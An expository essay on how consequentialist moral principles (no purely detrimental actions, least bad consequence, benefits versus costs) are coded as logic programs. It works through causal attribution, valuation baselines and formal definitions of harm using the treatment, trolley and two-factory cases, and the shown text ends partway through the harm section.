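# Consequentialist principles as computable rules: purely detrimental actions, the least bad consequence, and benefits versus costs

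## The three prescriptions and the machinery that applies them

Consequentialism is the view that actions are right or wrong only because of the value of what they bring about. If a lie is wrong, it is wrong because of the harm it does. Deontology, the usual rival, holds that the kind of action matters too, so that a lie can be wrong even when everyone is better off for it. Consequentialists disagree about which outcomes are good: some say happiness, some the agent's own interest, some respect for people's rights. They also have several ways of getting from the value of outcomes to a verdict on an action. The best known is act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the greatest total of good over bad. There are more modest prescriptions, though, and computer scientists have written three of them as rules that a program can apply:

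- An action is impermissible if its consequences are purely bad (the prohibition of purely detrimental actions).
- An action is impermissible if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of some other available action (the principle of least bad consequence).
- An action is impermissible if its bad consequences outweigh its good ones (the principle of benefits versus costs).

The list comes from computational ethics, the attempt to state moral principles in a form that a computer can use. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) coded all three in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, together with two kinds of utilitarianism and three deontological theories. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, later listed them among the principles that researchers had already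 formalised and cited the works that formalised them. Most of the works cited for these three prescriptions come from the group around Bourgne and Ganascia. The exception is work by Lindner and colleagues, who coded the principle of least bad consequence independently. The three are therefore a working selection by people who build such programs, not a canon that moral philosophers have agreed on.

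### Criterion and decision rule

Consequentialism can be a criterion of rightness or a decision rule. A criterion of rightness states what makes an action right, whether or not anyone can apply it when deciding. A decision rule is a procedure that takes a description of the options and returns the permissible ones. Much of the argument about utilitarianism has gone wrong by confusing the two.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. He was replying to critics who thought act utilitarianism unacceptable because attempts to apply it run into practical difficulties or paradoxes, and he argued that they had failed to separate the two. If act utilitarianism is only an account of what makes acts right, it can be true even if it is useless for deciding what to do in the moment.

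Using the criterion as a guide may even defeat it in some cases. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, distinguishes two kinds of hedonism about one's own life. Under subjective hedonism, people should work out, whenever they can, which act will make them happiest, and do it. Under objective hedonism, they should follow the course that would in fact make them happiest, even if that means not thinking about happiness. Railton gives the example of a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player wins more once he learns to care about playing for its own sake, and he would drop this attitude if it stopped working. Friendship may likewise make people happier when they care about their friends for their own sake. Railton adds that the happiest people may be those who reject hedonism altogether. Objective hedonism would survive even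 this as a criterion, because a hedonist who gave up the belief would do so in order to meet the criterion.

Railton suggests that the morally right act is the one that contributes most, in the long run, to a weighted sum of several values, including happiness, knowledge and autonomy, but he does not suggest that people compute this sum. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls views that separate the criterion of right action from the procedure for making decisions "indirect utilitarianism". Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

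A program must return an answer from the facts it holds, so a coded principle has to be a decision rule, and the practical complaints that Bales set aside apply fully to it. If the rule needs numbers that nobody has, that is a defect in the rule. But when a coded rule returns an objectionable verdict, a consequentialist in Railton's style can reply that accepting the criterion of rightness does not commit anyone to deciding in that way.

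Engineers tend to overlook the difference between consequentialism as a criterion of right action and as a decision procedure. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a report from the French research project that also funded the 2017 program, defines a consequentialist agent as one who weighs the morality of the consequences of each choice and picks the option with the best consequences. A consequentialist who defends only the criterion would not recognise this decision procedure as a definition of the view.

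The 2017 program does not have to guide anybody's decisions. Berreby and colleagues also mean it for appraising what other agents have done, and they leave open what an agent does with the assessment. Appraisal looks more like applying a criterion, but the program still works on somebody's description of the options and their effects, while Railton's criterion depends on what actually happens (he states his hedonist version in terms of actual outcomes). The three prescriptions are also less demanding than Railton's criterion. If one action has a harm of 1 and a benefit of 2, and another has a harm of 1 and a benefit of 10, both pass all three rules.

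### The treatment case

Berreby and colleagues test their rules on one medical case. A doctor has three experimental treatments for a disease that is harrowing and difficult to live with. The results for every 100 patients who take each treatment are as follows.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
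| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Of Gamma's 50 cures, 30 depend on organ transplants, and the organs come from the 30 patients whom the treatment killed. Without the transplants, those 30 recipients would have died.

The doctor can choose Alpha, Beta or Gamma, but cannot withhold treatment. The program involves no chance, although the figures look like success rates. The doctor simulates giving each treatment to a group of 100 people, and exactly the stated number live or die.

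The extended French version of 2018, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques* by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, explains why the doctor does not choose a treatment for each patient individually. The disease now has six variants, no test can tell them apart beforehand, and the treatments act too fast to be adjusted later. Each treatment cures some variants and kills patients who have others. Gamma, for instance, cures one variant, which 20 of the 100 patients have, and is fatal in three others, which together account for 30. The totals match those of 2017, but what happens to the organ recipients differs slightly. In the French version's code, they are patients whom Gamma has left alive but still sick, so a transplant ends an illness, whereas in the 2017 description it prevents a death.

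### From action to verdict in four stages

A programmer could simply tell the program whether Gamma is right or wrong, and some earlier programs did something close to this. Berreby and colleagues give the example of a program by Pereira and colleagues with a rule against intentional killing. The programmer had to specify for each action whether it was an intentional killing. The program did not work out how the action led to the death, and a new scenario needed a new program. The 2017 framework instead divides the work into four models, each passing its results to the next. Gamma shows how they fit together.

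The action model simulates what happens using the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment given the events so far. Facts that change over time are called fluents. Events change fluents, and include both the agent's actions and automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold. For example, the doctor gives Gamma at time 0. At time 1 the treatment has a harmful impact on 30 patients and a beneficial impact on 20, and these fluents trigger a killing of the 30 and a cure of the 20. The killing has a beneficial impact on 30 other patients, which triggers a second cure at time 2. Separate simulations run Alpha and Beta through the same steps from the same starting point. The output is a trace of which events occurred and which fluents held at each time.

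The causal model takes that trace and links its events. Like the parts of the program before it, it contains no ethics. An event leads to a fluent by making it true, a fluent leads to an event by being one of its preconditions, and these links form chains. In this model, the killing and both cures are therefore consequences of giving Gamma, and the second cure is also a consequence of the killing. Philosophers have many rival theories of causation, and a programmer can use a different one here.

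The next part is the valuation, which Berreby and colleagues call the model of the Good. It marks events as good or bad and can give each a weight. This doctor counts curing as good, killing as bad, and leaving a patient unchanged as neither.

Last, the model of the Right uses the causal links and the valuation to evaluate each action under each moral principle. The three prescriptions belong only to this stage. The framework is F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩, where A is the action model, C the causal model, G the model of the Good and R the model of the Right. An action α is permissible when the four together entail permissible(α).

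This arrangement lets a programmer replace one model, keep the other three, and see what difference it makes. Two people who disagree about Gamma can find out whether they disagree about the facts, about causation, about what is good, or about how good and bad consequences should decide the matter. Mistakes in an earlier model also carry through to later ones, so a rule in the last stage cannot take account of a death that the action model left out. Sarmiento and colleagues have kept the design in a later framework, ACE (action, causality and ethics), which they intend as an ethical supervisor inside autonomous agents.

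### Answer set programming and permission by default

Berreby and colleagues wrote all four models in answer set programming, a logic programming language in which a solver computes the sets of statements that satisfy a list of if-then rules. The rule against purely detrimental actions takes two lines, once the program has worked out which actions have a bad consequence (`hasBad`) and which have a good one (`hasGood`). With plainer names than the original, and without its labels for the principle, the simulation and the time, the lines are:

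```
impermissible(Action) :- hasBad(Action), not hasGood(Action).
permissible(Action) :- available(Action), not impermissible(Action).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and the capital letter in `Action` marks it as a variable that can stand for any action. Under these rules, an action is impermissible if it has a bad consequence and no good one. It is permissible if it is available and not impermissible.

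In ordinary logic, "not P" means that P is false. Here it means only that the program could not derive P. Treating a statement as false on this basis is called negation as failure, and it allows new information to overturn an old conclusion. If one good consequence is added to the file, an action that was impermissible becomes permissible. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion stays proven whatever anyone adds to the premises. Berreby and colleagues chose a logic that allows such revisions because moral judgements often change when someone points out an alternative, an indirect effect or an extenuating circumstance.

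The solver must also determine which statements can hold together, since `not` makes some conclusions depend on the absence of others. The French version gives the standard definition, due to Gelfond and Lifschitz. The procedure starts with a guessed set of statements. It removes every rule that contains `not P` where P is in the guess, then deletes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The resulting rules contain no negation, so the solver can apply them to the facts until nothing new appears. If the result is exactly the guessed set, that set is an answer set.

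For example, the program may list one bad consequence of poisoning a well and no good ones. One guess is that the poisoning is impermissible and not permissible. The solver removes the condition `not hasGood` from the first line, because the guess contains no good consequence, and deletes the whole second line, because the guess contains the impermissibility. Running what remains yields the known facts and the impermissibility, which matches the guess. The opposite guess is that the poisoning is permissible and not impermissible. The solver then removes both `not` conditions, so both lines apply and it derives that the poisoning is both impermissible and permissible. This result does not match the guess, so the guess fails.

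A program can have several answer sets or none, but this one has exactly one because its simulated world is deterministic. Berreby and colleagues say in the French version that the code could in theory run in Prolog, an older logic programming language, with a few adjustments.

The second of the two lines matters more morally than it seems to, because it makes permission the default. Every principle in the program has a line like it, and the French version replaces them all with one general rule: an action is permissible under a principle unless the program can show that it is impermissible under that principle. Berreby and colleagues give a practical reason, that most theories of the Right concentrate on saying which actions are inadmissible. But a consequentialist normally calls an act right because of its outcomes, whereas here an action passes all three rules even if nobody has entered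 any consequences for it.

A missing fact can therefore make the program either too permissive or too strict. If the programmer forgets a harm, the default may permit a harmful action. Forgetting a benefit may make the condition `not hasGood` succeed when it should fail, so that the program forbids an action that is harmless on balance. A more cautious designer could reverse the default and forbid whatever the program cannot show to be permissible, but the agent could then do very little until somebody had modelled the actions available to it.

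### Absolute and comparative rules

The prohibition of purely detrimental actions and the principle of benefits versus costs are absolute rules, under which an action's permissibility depends only on its own consequences. The principle of least bad consequence is a comparative rule, under which permissibility also depends on the other available actions. Berreby and colleagues call absolute rules "independent" and comparative rules "relative". Act utilitarianism and the criterion that Railton sketches are also comparative.

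If the doctor hears of a fourth treatment, the verdicts on Alpha, Beta and Gamma stay the same under an absolute rule but may change under a comparative one. A treatment that was permissible can then become impermissible, even though its effects on patients haven't changed. In the code, the comparative rules refer to a second action, `A2`, from a different simulation, so the program has to keep several simulations side by side.

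Two actions can tie for best, so a comparative rule can permit more than one action. Berreby and colleagues wrote in 2017 that comparative rules yield a unique permissible action, but the French version corrects this. It also distinguishes rules that pick out the best of the available options from rules that set a fixed standard. A fixed standard may leave the agent no permissible action, which cannot happen with a rule that picks out the best. Comparative rules mostly pick out the best and absolute rules set a fixed standard, but rule utilitarianism, as they code it, is an exception. It is comparative because it adds up the effects of all the actions that fall under the same moral rule, yet it sets a fixed standard because it forbids them all if the total is negative.

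If all three treatments had killed more patients than they cured, the principle of benefits versus costs would have forbidden them all. The program would then have left the doctor no permitted action, because withholding treatment is not on the list.

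## Deciding what counts as a consequence of an action

All three prescriptions judge an action by its consequences, so a program needs a list of those consequences before it can apply any rule. The trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, shows how much the judgment depends on how a programmer draws up that list. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead.

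### Three ways of linking an action to its results

The simplest method is to write the result into the definition of the action, so that pulling the lever causes one death and doing nothing causes five. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this makes pulling the lever bad in itself, much like shooting someone, only because of how the programmer defined it. This doesn't change the result of a purely consequentialist rule, which counts one death either way. The more serious problem for consequentialists is that the definition becomes false when circumstances change. If the side track is empty, the program still counts one death from pulling the lever.

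Another method compares the state of the world before and after an action, and attributes every change to the action. This works when the side track is empty, but fails when somebody else is also acting. In Sarmiento and colleagues' variant, a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track. Suppose the victim is one of the five. If the agent pulls the lever, two people die, and state comparison attributes both deaths to the agent, including the one the hitman caused. Results written in beforehand are also wrong here, because they still attribute five deaths to doing nothing when the trolley can kill only four people.

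Tracing a chain of events avoids both mistakes. The programmer defines the lever by its effect on the trolley's path, and the program works out whom the trolley hits. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) divides the tracks into numbered sections. The trolley starts on section 0 of the main track, with five workmen on section 4 and one person on section 3 of the side track. Two automatic events, running and crashing, then determine what happens. Crashing has priority over running, so the trolley stops when it hits someone. The model also covers the variant in which the agent pushes an onlooker off a bridge into the trolley's path. A hitman's shot would be another event, with its own chain leading to the victim's death.

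This flexibility is uncommon even in formal work on causation. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* points out that many formal models must change completely when the story changes slightly, for example when Billy's rock breaks a bottle instead of Suzy's.

### The chain rule of the 2017 program

Berreby and colleagues find the chains in their 2017 program with three rules. Without the labels for the simulation, they are:

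```
cons(E,T,F) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F), holds(F,T+1).
cons(F,T,E) :- occurs(E,T), prec(F,E), holds(F,T).
cons(E1,T1,E3) :- cons(E1,T1,C2), cons(C2,T2,E3),
                  event(E1), event(E3), T2>T1.
```

`cons(X,T,Y)` means that Y is a consequence of X, where T is the time of X. The first rule links an event to a fluent among its effects, and the second links a fluent to an event that has it as a precondition (`prec`). The third rule joins these links and can apply repeatedly, so the transplant cures count as consequences of giving Gamma.

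The rules have two gaps. First, they do not check whether the condition was already true before the event. If someone presses a switch to turn on a light that is already on, the light's being on counts as a consequence of the press. Second, they do not check whether the condition stayed true until it triggered the next event. Suppose a cook lights a stove, a colleague turns it off, a visitor lights it again, and a cloth then falls on the flame and catches fire. The program counts the fire as a consequence of the cook's action, because that action made "the stove is lit" true and "the stove is lit" was later a precondition of the fire.

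Sarmiento and colleagues close both gaps. They count a condition as an actual effect of an event only if it was false beforehand, and they require it to stay true until it helps cause the outcome.

### Two factories and one lake

Harder cases arise when two actions would each have been enough to produce the harm. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a village whose drinking water comes from a lake by way of a river and a treatment plant. The plant cannot treat the water adequately once pollution reaches a threshold. One factory on the lake makes connected speakers and gives local people jobs. Another makes life-saving medicines, and its wastewater is normally clean, but the facility that treats it has broken down. Either factory's discharge alone is now enough to leave the village without drinking water.

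In one version the speaker factory starts production a few hours before the medicine factory, and in the other they start at the same time. Both are cases of overdetermination, in which more than one source is enough to cause the harm.

The but-for test, common in law, counts an act as a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have occurred without it. If either the speaker factory or the medicine factory had stayed idle, the other would still have spoiled the water. Under this test, neither launch is therefore a cause in either version, even though the villagers have no water. Sarmiento and colleagues report that the test underlies much of the earlier work in computational ethics that models causation, including that of Lindner and colleagues.

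They replace it with the NESS test of the legal scholar Richard Wright. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A cause no longer has to be necessary for the harm itself, only for the sufficiency of one such set. When both factories start together at time 0, the program works backwards:

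1. The villagers lack water at time 3 because the treatment plant failed at time 2.
2. The plant failed because the lake was over the threshold, which resulted from a discharge at time 1.
3. The discharge occurs if there is speaker wastewater, or if there is medicine wastewater and the medicine factory's treatment facility is broken. Both alternatives were true at time 1.
4. Each alternative was sufficient, and every element of it was necessary to it. The causes are therefore both launches and the broken facility.

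When the speaker factory starts first, only its wastewater exists at the time of the discharge that spoils the lake, so the cause is its launch rather than the medicine factory's.

The choice of test changes what a consequence-based rule forbids. Suppose the loss of water has a weight of −10, the medicines 7 and the jobs 2. The principle of benefits versus costs then gives these results:

| Test and timing | Launching speakers | Launching medicines |
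|---|---|---|
| But-for, either version | 2, permitted | 7, permitted |
| NESS, both together | −8, forbidden | −3, forbidden |
| NESS, speakers first | −8, forbidden | 7, permitted |

Under the but-for test, the harm is not a consequence of any factory's launch. The rule against purely detrimental actions therefore could not forbid launching the speaker factory, even if it produced nothing of value. The NESS test avoids this problem, but when the factories start together, it counts the full harm of 10 against each, for a total of 20. It also makes the medicine factory's launch permissible if the factory waits a few hours, even though the villagers are no better off.

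Sarmiento and colleagues would not regard the waiting result as a fault in the test. Like Wright, they separate the factual question of what caused an injury from the question of who should answer for it, which depends on policy. In their example, a person is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with three parallel switches, any one of which can complete the circuit. One agent closes a switch, and a moment later a second agent closes another while a third turns on the power. All three actions count as causes of the shock. Someone may feel that the earlier switch matters more, but on this view that is a judgement about responsibility.

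Sarmiento and colleagues reject Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation, which they describe as the dominant one, for the same reason. The definition handles overdetermination by considering what would have happened without the act while certain other events are held fixed, even in combinations that could not physically occur. Researchers disagree about which events may be held fixed, and Sarmiento and colleagues regard that choice as a matter of policy too.

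Their definition assumes that each event has only one possible result. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Rostamigiv and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and distinguishes what certainly causes an outcome from what possibly causes it.

### Omissions and simultaneous actions

The 2017 chain rule gives a strange result in the ordinary trolley problem. Pulling the lever leads to one death, but the survival of the other five is not an event, so it does not count as a consequence. If the valuation simply marks killing as bad, pulling the lever is a purely detrimental action and the program forbids it. Doing nothing is not an event either, so the five deaths are not a consequence of anyone's conduct.

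*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added both missing pieces. One event prevents a second if it removes one of the second event's conditions, directly or further up the causal chain, while all the other conditions hold and the second event does not occur. Because the other conditions must hold, a driver on an empty road gets no credit for preventing a collision.

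They also treat an omission as an event tied to a particular action. The omission occurs when the action is possible, nothing with higher priority overtakes it, and the agent does not perform it. An omission changes nothing in the simulated world, but in the causal model its effects are the opposite of the action's. Failing to turn off a light counts as keeping it on, and failing to pull the lever counts as keeping the trolley on the main track, so the program can trace the five deaths to the omission.

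A programmer who uses both additions has to be careful about counting the same lives twice. If each death counts as 1, pulling the lever scores 4, for five deaths prevented and one caused, and failing to pull it scores −4. The gap of 8 is twice the real difference of four lives, although the two options are still in the right order.

An action can also lead to harm through someone else's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, then in the 2018 model Pat's action causes the harm and John only enables Pat's action. Legal theorists disagree about whether an accomplice causes the wrong, and Berreby and colleagues show that one extra line of code makes John a cause as well. A consequentialist has good reason to add that line, since the harm to Sam is part of what follows from John telling Pat.

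The 2018 program allows at most one action at each moment, so it cannot represent two factories starting together. Berreby and colleagues left overdetermination to future work. *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021) presents an action model with several agents and simultaneous actions, and discusses how this affects ethical assessment and allows omissions to be modelled precisely. In the version that Sarmiento and colleagues use, any number of events can occur at one moment. If one event would make a fluent true and another would make it false, a priority ordering can settle which one occurs.

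### Four counterfactual questions

Berreby and colleagues kept counterfactual reasoning in 2018, but moved it to a later stage. Once the program has found a causal chain from an agent's choice to an outcome, it asks four questions about the link:

- **Simple counterfactual validity:** would the outcome have failed to occur if the agent had chosen otherwise and all else had stayed the same?
- **Cruciality:** was this the only choice that could have brought the outcome about?
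- **Extrinsic necessity:** without this choice, was the outcome unavoidable anyway?
- **Elicited necessity:** did this choice make the outcome unavoidable?

The program answers these questions by rerunning the story with the choice reversed, and then with every possible combination of later choices. One example of elicited necessity is a cook who lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can come in to turn it off. If the cook instead expects the next baker to turn it off, but the baker doesn't arrive, the fire was still avoidable when the cook left.

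The answers can conflict. Suppose the speaker factory is launched a few hours before the medicine factory, and nobody can clean the lake. The launch fails simple counterfactual validity, because the medicine factory would have spoiled the water anyway, and it is not crucial either. But the harm was not extrinsically necessary, since both factories could have stayed idle, and the launch made it unavoidable. Berreby and colleagues think that failing counterfactual validity tends to reduce responsibility and that elicited necessity tends to increase it.

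They suggest that such distinctions could also refine consequentialist theories by helping to decide which consequences are relevant. This would need care, because a programmer who counted only the consequences that pass simple counterfactual validity would be back to using the but-for test, under which the spoiled water is not a consequence of anyone's action.

### Whether consequentialism needs causal attribution

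Sarmiento and colleagues think it obvious that consequentialist principles depend on causation, but a classical consequentialist could disagree. Classical act utilitarianism compares the whole outcomes of the options, so whatever is the same in all of them cancels out. In the hitman variant, two people die if the agent pulls the lever and five die otherwise. The person who was shot is dead in both outcomes, so it makes no difference whose action the program counts as the cause of that death. In 2017, Berreby and colleagues described a right action as one that brings about a good state of affairs or the best one, even though their code adds up events in a causal chain.

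The three prescriptions are harder to apply without attributing consequences to actions. An agent might give a stranger a meal while a hitman, whom the agent could not have stopped, kills someone across town. If the whole outcome counts as the consequence of giving the meal, the bad outweighs the good, and the principle of benefits versus costs forbids giving the meal, along with almost everything else the agent could do that day. The principle of least bad consequence instead permits too much. The murder is the worst event whatever the agent does, so all the options tie and the rule permits every one of them, including those that do some lesser harm. An absolute rule could instead measure each outcome against a baseline, but someone would have to choose that baseline.

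When a harm is overdetermined, a program that attributes consequences to individual actions can disagree with classical consequentialism. Suppose the speaker factory will start regardless of what the medicine factory does, and that if both start, they start at the same time. With the weights used above, the total outcome is −1 if the medicine factory starts (7 + 2 − 10) and −8 if it stays idle (2 − 10). A classical consequentialist would therefore tell the medicine factory to start. A program that uses the NESS test gives starting a weight of −3 (7 − 10), so it forbids starting under the benefits versus costs principle.

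The program's verdict has some merit, because the village would be better off if neither factory started, with a total of 0. But if the jobs were worth 4, running both factories would give a total of 1, and the NESS version would still forbid each launch. Deciding whether the factories should run together requires assessing the two launches as a pair, and both tests assess only one launch at a time. In 2018, Berreby and colleagues named responsibility for sets of choices, including those of groups of agents, as future work.

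### The last time point

A program also has to stop simulating at some moment. The 2018 code numbers its moments from 1 to n, and Sarmiento and colleagues likewise use a fixed final moment. The choice of final moment can reverse a verdict. If the simulation of Gamma stopped at time 1, it would include the 30 deaths and the first 20 cures but not the 30 transplant cures at time 2. Gamma's balance would be −10 instead of 20, so the principle of benefits versus costs would forbid it, and act utilitarianism would select Beta.

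Consequentialism as a criterion of rightness counts all the effects of an action, however remote. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that this leaves people with almost no idea which actions are right. Any act that affects who is born goes on affecting who exists in every later generation. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. The foreseeable effects of an action are a tiny part of the total, so they give us very little evidence about whether the total is good.

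A consequentialist who defends only the criterion can accept this, but a program needs a decision rule. A more useful reply for programmers is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), defends the reply for simple cases such as helping someone across a road. For any story in which helping leads to a distant disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. She thinks the reply fails when there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones. For instance, saving lives through a health charity may change the size of the population, which could be good or bad.

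A cut-off gives everything after the last moment a weight of zero. This is reasonable in Greaves's simple cases but hard to defend in the others. Running the simulation longer would not solve the problem, because the program simulates only the events that somebody has described. In the treatment case, nothing of moral importance happens in the simulation after time 2, because no rule covers what the cured patients do with the rest of their lives.

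## Deciding which consequences are good or bad, and by how much

After the program traces the consequences of an action, the valuation determines how good or bad they are. Berreby and colleagues wrote two valuations in 2017, one based on values and one on rights, and ran the treatment case with each. Both runs used the same patients, treatments and causal chains, but the two valuations ranked the treatments in opposite orders.

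### Values, rights and the weight of an event

A value in this program is an idea of what is desirable, such as helpfulness. An event that involves people is good in relation to a value if it displays that value, bad if it displays the value's negation, and neutral if it does neither. The doctor recognises only helpfulness, so curing someone counts as good and killing someone counts as bad.

A right is a justified claim that people can make on others. The rights valuation comes from what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", in which respect for rights is itself the good to maximise. (Nozick rejected this view, because he thought that rights limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal.) With plainer names than the original, the code is:

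```
bad(Event,N,Right)  :- right(Right), involves(Event,N),
                       violates(Event,Right).
good(Event,N,Right) :- right(Right), involves(Event,N),
                       not violates(Event,Right).
```

`N` is the number of people the event involves. An event that involves people is bad in relation to the right if it violates that right, and good otherwise. The `not` is negation as failure, so an event counts as respecting a right unless someone has entered a violation.

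The weight of an event E depends on how many people it affects (n), how much each member of the affected group counts (g), and how much the value or right counts (v):

weight(E) = Σ n·g·v over the values and rights for which E is good − Σ n·g·v over those for which E is bad

With g, a programmer can count saving a child for more than saving an adult. With v, the right to life can count for more than the right to property. The doctor sets both to 1, so the weight of an event is simply the number of people involved, with a plus or a minus sign. Adding up the weights of each treatment's consequences gives:

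| Treatment | Helpfulness | Right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 − 20 = −5 | 15 + 65 − 20 = 60 |
| Beta | 30 − 25 = 5 | 30 + 45 − 25 = 50 |
| Gamma | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 + 20 − 30 = 40 |

These totals fit Berreby and colleagues' report that act utilitarianism permits only Gamma under helpfulness and only Alpha under the right to life.

The order reverses because leaving someone ill does not violate the right to life, so it now counts as a good outcome and earns the same point as a cure. Each treatment scores 100 minus twice the number of deaths, regardless of how many patients it cures. A sugar pill that did nothing would score 100, while a drug that cured 99 patients and killed one would score 98.

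Adding a second right produces an even odder result. Suppose the doctor also recognises a right to property, with the same weight. Killing 30 patients violates no property right, so it counts as good for property (+30) and bad for life (−30), and its total weight is 0. A third right that killing does not violate would make the total positive.

The order of the treatments under the right to life is still what a utilitarianism of rights should produce, since Alpha violates the fewest rights and Gamma the most. The problem is the sign of the values. If a programmer marked violations as bad and everything else as neutral, the values would be −20, −25 and −30. The order would stay the same, but the principle of benefits versus costs would forbid all three treatments, whereas it permits all three at 60, 50 and 40.

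### Good or bad compared with what

When we call an outcome a benefit or a harm, we compare it with some other situation, the baseline. The helpfulness valuation in effect uses the status quo as its baseline. The patients were ill before the treatment, so a cure counts as a gain, a death as a loss, and continued illness as zero.

Another possible baseline is inaction. If the disease would have left every untreated patient bedridden within a year, the 65 patients whose condition Alpha leaves unchanged are better off than they would have been without Alpha. Their outcomes count as neutral compared with the status quo but as benefits compared with inaction.

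A third possibility is to compare each option with the best of the others. On the helpfulness scores, Alpha is 25 worse than Gamma, Beta is 15 worse than Gamma, and Gamma is 15 better than Beta. Only Gamma's difference is positive, so the principle of benefits versus costs becomes act utilitarianism.

Act utilitarianism does not need a baseline, because it uses only the order of the options' totals, and subtracting the same amount from every total leaves that order unchanged. An absolute rule that depends on whether a total is above or below zero does need one.

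In *Good and bad actions*, Norcross (1997) argued that consequentialists cannot give a satisfactory account of what makes an action good, at least on the most natural approach. On that approach, an action is good if the world would have been worse without it. But whether the world would have been worse depends on what the agent would have done instead.

Two cases from his later book, *Morality by Degrees* (2020), show the difficulty. In one, an agent can carry ten people out of a burning building one at a time. She rescues nine and stops, exhausted and burned. If the baseline is the best alternative, her action was bad, because she could have rescued all ten. Inaction seems a better baseline here. In the other case, an agent pushes a button that kills nine people, although he could have pushed one that kills nobody. If he had pushed nothing, the nine would have died anyway. Compared with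 inaction, he has made them no worse off, yet most people would say that he harmed them. Here the best alternative seems to be the right baseline. Using what the agent would otherwise have done as the baseline does not help either, because rescuing nine would then be bad if the rescuer would otherwise have saved all ten.

Norcross concludes that actions are only better or worse than particular alternatives, and he thinks recognising this strengthens consequentialism. On this view, rescuing nine people is better than rescuing none and worse than rescuing ten, and there is no further fact about whether it is good. He also argues that a consequentialist cannot, strictly speaking, call one person's action better than another person's. So when a program appraises other agents, a score of 20 for an action in one situation does not show that it was better than an action that scored 5 in another,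 where 5 may have been the best score available.

In the later book, Norcross lets people keep calling actions good or harmful, and the context of the conversation settles which alternative they have in mind. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects this account and defends the standard one, on which some acts are harmful without qualification. He objects that on Norcross's view nobody can assess a claim about harm without knowing the conversation it came from. His own account appears to compare the act with what would have happened if the agent had exercised no agency. Norcross replies that this could mean that the agent stood by or that the agent was absent. The two can differ a great deal. If the doctor stands by, the patients stay ill, but if the doctor is absent, a colleague may give them Gamma.

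Norcross admits that there may be no simple method for finding the appropriate alternative to use as a baseline. People can often manage without one because they share a context, but a program needs the baseline written down.

A consequentialist could also answer that some states are good or bad in themselves. Pain is bad whatever the alternative was, so a scale for valuing experiences might have a natural zero. This answer works less well for death, which is bad mainly because of the life the person would otherwise have had. In the treatment case, killing is the only bad event. If Norcross is right, consequentialism gives no reason to divide permissible from impermissible actions at the point set by the principle of benefits versus costs.

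### Two formal definitions of harm

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for a program to calculate it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which the programmer chooses. If the actual outcome is y, the harm is:

h = Σ P(y\*) · max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y\* ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have had, U is how good an outcome is for the person affected, and P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given everything that actually happened. The maximum ensures that only outcomes better than the actual one count. The definition of benefit is the same, but with the subtraction reversed.

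Their main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Taking no treatment as the default, and assuming that Treatment 2 is as likely to kill patients who would have recovered as those who would not, the results for every 100 patients are:

| | Survive | Survive only because of treatment | Die only because of treatment |
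|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Benefit minus harm is 30 for both treatments, the difference between the 80 patients who survive and the 50 who would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals this difference in general. Anyone who looks only at survival will be indifferent between the treatments, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived. The helpfulness valuation would also score both treatments at 60, from 60 cures for Treatment 1 and 80 cures minus 20 killings for Treatment 2.

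To separate them, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty of λ times the harm, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. Any λ above zero favours Treatment 1. They also tried the method on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with a dose of zero as the default. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

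Totals alone are not enough to apply this definition. Calculating the 10 deaths in the table requires knowing which patients would have recovered without treatment, or at least how likely it was that those killed were among them. Researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the calculation depends on a causal model.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

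1. The person's outcome is worse than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

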